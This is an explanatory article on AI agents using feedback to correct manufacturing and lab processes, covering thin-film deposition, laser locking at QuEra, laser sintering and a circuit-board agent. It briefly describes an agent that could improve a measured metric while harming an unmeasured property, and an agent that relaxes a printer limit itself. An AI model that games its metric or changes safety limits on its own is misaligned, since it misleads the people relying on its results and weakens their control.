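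A low weight makes the estimate lag further behind when the process actually drifts. If the true rate falls by 0.5% per run, the estimate eventually lags it by about 0.5%/*λ*, which is 1% for *λ* = 0.5 and 5% for *λ* = 0.1. Qin, Cherry and colleagues report in *Control and Monitoring of Semiconductor Manufacturing Processes* that the method can fail under severe drift even with a high weight. Some controllers therefore add a second average that estimates the trend. The second average is harder to tune and can amplify noise, so factories use it less.

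### Blaming the wrong cause

The update assumes that a wrong rate caused the error. Suppose the rate really is 0.050 nm/s, but no material reaches the surface in the first 10 seconds. A 200-second run meant to deposit 10 nm then deposits only 9.5 nm. The software lowers its stored rate and eventually settles at 0.0476 nm/s, which gives a run time of 210 seconds and a 10 nm film. That rate works for a 10 nm target, but for a 2 nm film the software calculates 42 seconds and produces only 1.6 nm. The mirror agent made the opposite mistake with its ruthenium layers, attributing the error to lost time when the cause was a slow rate.

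Drift makes this worse. Wang and He divide a result into a part that depends on the setting, such as rate times time, and an offset that doesn't. If the offset drifts steadily, a controller that corrects only the rate cannot keep the output near the target, whatever weight it uses. A controller that corrects only the offset fails in the same way when the rate drifts.

Corrections can also go wrong when one machine makes different products. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) describes earlier work on two products that shared a tool. A single correction for both could become unstable if the process drifted and the model's error differed between the products. Separate corrections avoided this, but each goes out of date during a long break in making its product, so the first runs after the break can be far off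 target.

### Late results and drifting instruments

Qin and colleagues call a measurement delay "almost inevitable" in chip manufacturing. Some electrical tests can't be run until many steps are complete, and Su et al. (2008) put the typical interval at days to a week. If the rate falls by 0.5% per run and each result arrives ten runs late, the estimate lags by a further 5%.

Delays can also cause an agent to overcorrect. Suppose its first film is 20% too thin, and it correctly lengthens the next run from 200 to 250 seconds. If it then rereads the same laboratory report before the next result arrives and adds another 25%, the third run lasts 312 seconds and produces a 12.5 nm film. Ai and colleagues describe a controller that avoids this by updating its estimate only when a new measurement arrives. Each measurement must also be labeled with its run number. Otherwise, the software may divide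 the thickness from one run by the time from another.

Ai and colleagues also give equations for when a delayed loop becomes unstable, so that each correction overshoots by more than the last. Their controller corrects the fixed part of the result and assumes how strongly the output responds to the setting. With a weight of 0.5 and no delay, the loop stays stable if the true response is up to four times the assumed one. The limit drops to three times when results arrive one run late and to about 2.6 times when they arrive two runs late. The assumed response should rarely be that far off on a calibrated machine, so late results probably spoil products more often than they cause instability.

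A drifting thickness gauge would mislead the agent much as the humidity sensor did in the RISE kiln test. If the gauge read 5% low, the films would come out about 10.5 nm thick. Qin and colleagues point out that run-to-run controllers compensate for drift in the equipment but not in the measurements. They propose using the electrical tests on the chips to adjust the thickness targets of the individual steps. An electrical test doesn't depend on the thickness gauge, and it measures a property the customer needs.

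### Improving only what the instrument measures

An agent that corrects its recipe from one measurement may improve that measurement while making something else worse. If the dryer's agent is judged on moisture and drying time, it has a reason to raise the air temperature to the 80 °C ceiling. The granules reach 2% water sooner, but if heat breaks down the drug in them, the tablets will contain less of it, and moisture readings won't show the loss. Similarly, the third mirror in the deposition study passed on its average period even though its ruthenium layers were thin.

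A better optimizer doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because it is more likely to find settings that sacrifice the unmeasured property. The remedy is to measure that property too, at least on some products, or restrict the search to settings where people already know it is acceptable.

### Test pieces, limits and approval

The agent can try a correction on a cheap test piece first, but the piece has to resemble the product in whatever the correction affects. The 10 seconds of lost time would have been harder to detect with a thick test film than with a thin one, because 10 seconds is a smaller share of the longer run that a thick film needs.

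Limits on each update reduce the effect of a bad measurement. Suppose somebody records the first 8.0 nm film as 4.0 nm. With *λ* = 0.5, the believed rate drops from 0.050 to 0.035 nm/s, and the next film is 11.4 nm thick. If each update can change the rate by at most 10%, the rate drops only to 0.045 nm/s and the next film is 8.9 nm thick, the same as it would be with the correct reading. Qin and colleagues describe some controllers that limit the settings and others that penalize large changes between runs.

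A cap also slows down large corrections, even when they are right. The mirror agent raised its carbon rate by 37%, and with a 10% cap it would have made several more bad mirrors. When a measurement calls for a change beyond the cap, pausing to ask a person to check the measurement is therefore better than silently applying a smaller change.

The agent also needs rules for when to leave the recipe alone and when to stop correcting it. If films normally vary by 0.2 nm, a film of 9.9 nm is no reason to change the recipe. In the worked example, the error should roughly halve with each run. If the second film is as thin as the first, the explanation is wrong, and further runs will mostly waste material. The agent can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as stopping to seek a diagnosis after two failed corrections in a row.

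Finally, a person should approve changes to the stored calibration. An agent might use a rate of 0.045 nm/s for its next run, but other people and agents rely on the value in the laboratory's records. Whoever approves the new value should see the measurements used to calculate it, and any that conflict with it.

### Why feedback must not change the safety limits

In the worked example, feedback changes the estimated deposition rate, which changes the deposition time, but the permitted range stays at 10 to 600 seconds. If the thickness gauge sticks at 1 nm, with *λ* = 0.5 and no cap on updates, the calculated times go from 200 to 364 to 661 seconds, and the safety layer refuses the third. If feedback could also raise the upper limit because the films kept measuring thin, the faulty gauge would both produce an excessive command and remove the protection against it.

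Product measurements are also the wrong kind of evidence for a safety limit. If the 600-second limit keeps the source from overheating, a film's thickness does not indicate how close the source came to damage. Even a thousand good films made in 250 seconds each would not show that 700 seconds is safe.

Sometimes the correct time exceeds the limit. If the source has worn so far that a 10 nm film takes 667 seconds, the refusal is useful because it alerts somebody to the worn source. Engineers may then decide to raise the limit, but they should do so outside the feedback loop, after reviewing the hazard.

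### From experiments to a fixed laser controller

An agent can also use feedback for a limited time and then turn what it has learned into an ordinary program. For example, Claude wrote a script for aligning a laser after watching the beam through a camera. Anthropic reports this from its own observation and doesn't give the number of trials, the success rate or the remaining error. It also doesn't say whether the script checks the camera or merely repeats the same movements. A script that checks the camera could adapt if somebody bumped a mirror, whereas one that repeats the same movements would fail.

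The company QuEra builds quantum computers that store information in single atoms and control them with lasers, each of which has to stay at a precise frequency. Feedback circuits normally keep a laser locked to that frequency, but a strong disturbance can push it into a neighbouring mode, a different frequency at which it is also stable. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* explains that the laser then looks locked although its frequency is wrong. To recover, a controller has to move the coarse adjustment past a threshold and ease it back in time to catch the right mode. It then checks the frequency against an absolute wavelength reference, because the lock signal alone can't show whether the laser is in the right mode.

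Four specialists had spent about three weeks on a recovery script that handled only the faults they had foreseen. QuEra then gave Claude control of a dedicated test bench with about $0.7 million of equipment, within safety limits that people had set. Claude worked day and night across hundreds of fault scenarios, trying a solution, analysing the result and refining the solution. According to BitMat's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici*, which relays the company's announcement, engineers defined the task, checked each step and set the criteria for success. The result was a conventional program that the engineers could inspect and that runs without a language model making decisions.

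The controller recovered the lock without human intervention in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), according to *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Most recoveries took less than six seconds and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a specialist. iXBT credits the controller to engineers who worked from Claude's solutions, while BitMat's version of the announcement credits it to the agent.

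With five failures in 700 trials, the true failure rate for faults like these is probably between 0.2% and 1.7%. But the researchers created the faults deliberately, on one subsystem outside a working quantum computer, so faults in the field may be harder. The success rate is also QuEra's own figure, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

### A sintering machine tuned over seven builds

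In 3D printing, an agent can correct a part while the machine is still making it. LLM-3D Print, an early example from 2024, photographed each layer of a plastic part from above, and agents based on GPT-4o changed the settings for the following layers when they detected a defect. In compression tests, a part made this way withstood about five times the peak load of the same part made without the agents. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani, 2026) gives this figure in a summary of the work, but not the number of parts tested.

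The agent built by Pak and colleagues corrects settings between builds, as in run-to-run control. Their machine uses selective laser sintering, which spreads nylon powder in thin layers and fuses it with a laser. After each build, the researchers pulled and bent standard test bars in a testing machine. The agent, which used the model Claude Fable, compared the results with those from earlier builds and proposed new settings. The user could see the settings and the agent's reasoning before starting the next build.

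For a new powder, the agent could first print a grid of 25 small patches, each at a different laser energy, to find which energies fuse the powder at all. The agent then guided four builds with a nylon called PA11 Onyx and three with a blend of two other nylon powders. The table lists the best test bar from each build.

| Build | Powder | Laser energy (mJ/mm) | Spot overlap | Surface temperature (°C) | Stiffness (MPa) | Tensile strength (MPa) |
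|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | PA11 Onyx | 36 | 50% | 186 | 934 | 15.7 |
| P | PA11 Onyx | 32 | 33% | 186 | 827 | 16.6 |
| Q | PA11 Onyx | 32 | 50% | 186 | 1,323 | 22.1 |
| R | PA11 Onyx | 34 | 50% | 188 | 1,571 | 36.3 |
| S | Blend | 48 | 50% | 168 | 1,092 | 14.4 |
| T | Blend | 56 | 50% | 168 | 1,675 | 35.2 |
| U | Blend | 56 | 50% | 172 | 1,678 | 44.4 |

The improvement is large for both powders. The PA11 parts reached 94% of the manufacturer's published stiffness (1,680 MPa) but 66% of its published tensile strength (55 MPa), so Pak and colleagues' description of the results as similar to the specification is accurate only for stiffness.

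It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the agent's choices. Before the agent took over, the researchers had tuned the machine by hand with a glass-filled nylon. Four of those builds had the same listed energy, overlap and temperature, but the stiffness of their best bars ranged from 1,040 to 2,817 MPa. The researchers could not reproduce the highest value and discarded it, but the other three still differed by almost a factor of two. Other settings may have changed between these builds, and the machine was still being calibrated. Even so, with that much variation, one build per setting isn't enough to establish that the 19% gain in stiffness between builds Q and R came from the new settings. The energy and the temperature also both changed in build R, so their effects can't be separated.

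Reporting only the best bar also hides differences between bars. Bars near one side of the machine were consistently stiffer than those on the other side, probably because the surface heated unevenly, and one bar in build Q broke before the test. A new setting could raise the best value without improving the weaker side, and a buyer who needs every part to hold would care more about the weakest bar than the strongest. The researchers noticed the uneven stiffness and asked the agent for more even results in build U. The agent raised the surface temperature by 4 °C, and the variation decreased but did not disappear.

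The hand-tuned powder took about 15 builds and the agent's powders took three or four, but this doesn't show that the agent was faster. The researchers used the early builds to calibrate the machine, and the agent could learn from their results.

### A circuit board that failed one of its tests

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs a circuit board, makes it, tests it and proposes a better one. A robot arm carries the board between a printer that draws circuits in silver ink, a machine that places the components, and a test station. The agent, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, first rehearses the whole job in a digital twin of the bench.

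The board was a notch filter, which removes one frequency from a signal and lets the others through. This one was meant to remove the 60 Hz hum of the American power grid. The agent turned a plain-language request into numerical requirements and wrote a program, the acceptance code, to check whether the board met them. A person read the plan and agreed to it in one sentence, and a person stood at the emergency stop as another safeguard. The agent completed all 42 steps in 2 hours 39 minutes without further help.

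There was one run and one board. A real-time simulator, which generates test signals and records the response, measured the board at 96 frequencies. At 60 Hz the board weakened the signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original size, which met the requirement of 1/100. But at 1 Hz, where the signal should have passed almost unchanged, it lost 14% of its size, about twice the permitted loss. The acceptance code passes a board only if it meets every requirement, so this board failed. The agent reported the failure and did not relax the requirement, although it had chosen that limit itself.

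An oscilloscope, a second instrument that records voltages, agreed with the simulator wherever it took a valid reading. A flaw in the agent's test program limited valid readings to six of the 96 frequencies, but the researchers later repeated the measurement and found the same agreement. This is good evidence that the signal at the board's output really was too weak at 1 Hz. It doesn't show whether the board or the test equipment weakened the signal, because both instruments were connected to the same output and any current drawn there affects both readings.

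The agent concluded that something was drawing more current from the output than the design allowed for. It calculated a total load resistance of about 340 kΩ instead of the expected 909 kΩ. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra current could be leaking across the board or flowing into the simulator's input. The simulator's manual lists a 500 kΩ path to ground in addition to the 1 MΩ the agent had included. If those two paths act in parallel, their combined resistance is about 333 kΩ, so the simulator could explain almost the entire discrepancy. In that case, the agent's model of the simulator was wrong, and the board may have matched its design.

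The agent had already caught a clearer case of a bad test while rehearsing on the digital twin. Its first plan measured at 25 frequencies, none between 56 and 68 Hz, so the test would have missed the deepest part of the notch and failed a correct board. The agent might then have redesigned the circuit unnecessarily. To fill the gap, it added closely spaced points around 60 Hz.

The bench's code fixes most safety limits, including those on the arm's speed, the printer bed's temperature and the areas the arm may not enter. An exception is the printer's limit on uneven boards, which the agent relaxes after printing, because the dried ink stands above the surface, and restores before the next board. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an adjustment to the process, since the limit mainly detects a badly seated board. If the limit also keeps the nozzle from striking the board, the agent is changing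 a machine limit, and a person should set the allowed range.

For the next board, the agent proposed resistors with a tenth of the resistance and capacitors with ten times the capacitance. This keeps the notch at the same frequency and makes the output much less sensitive to the load, whichever source is responsible. In the updated model, the loss at 1 Hz falls to about 2%. The change also makes the board draw ten times as much current from whatever supplies its signal. At the full 10 volts and high frequencies, that current reaches 15 milliamps, the most the simulator's output is rated to supply. None of the acceptance tests checks this current. The agent drew the new board and rehearsed its construction, but has not yet built it or measured whether the correction works.
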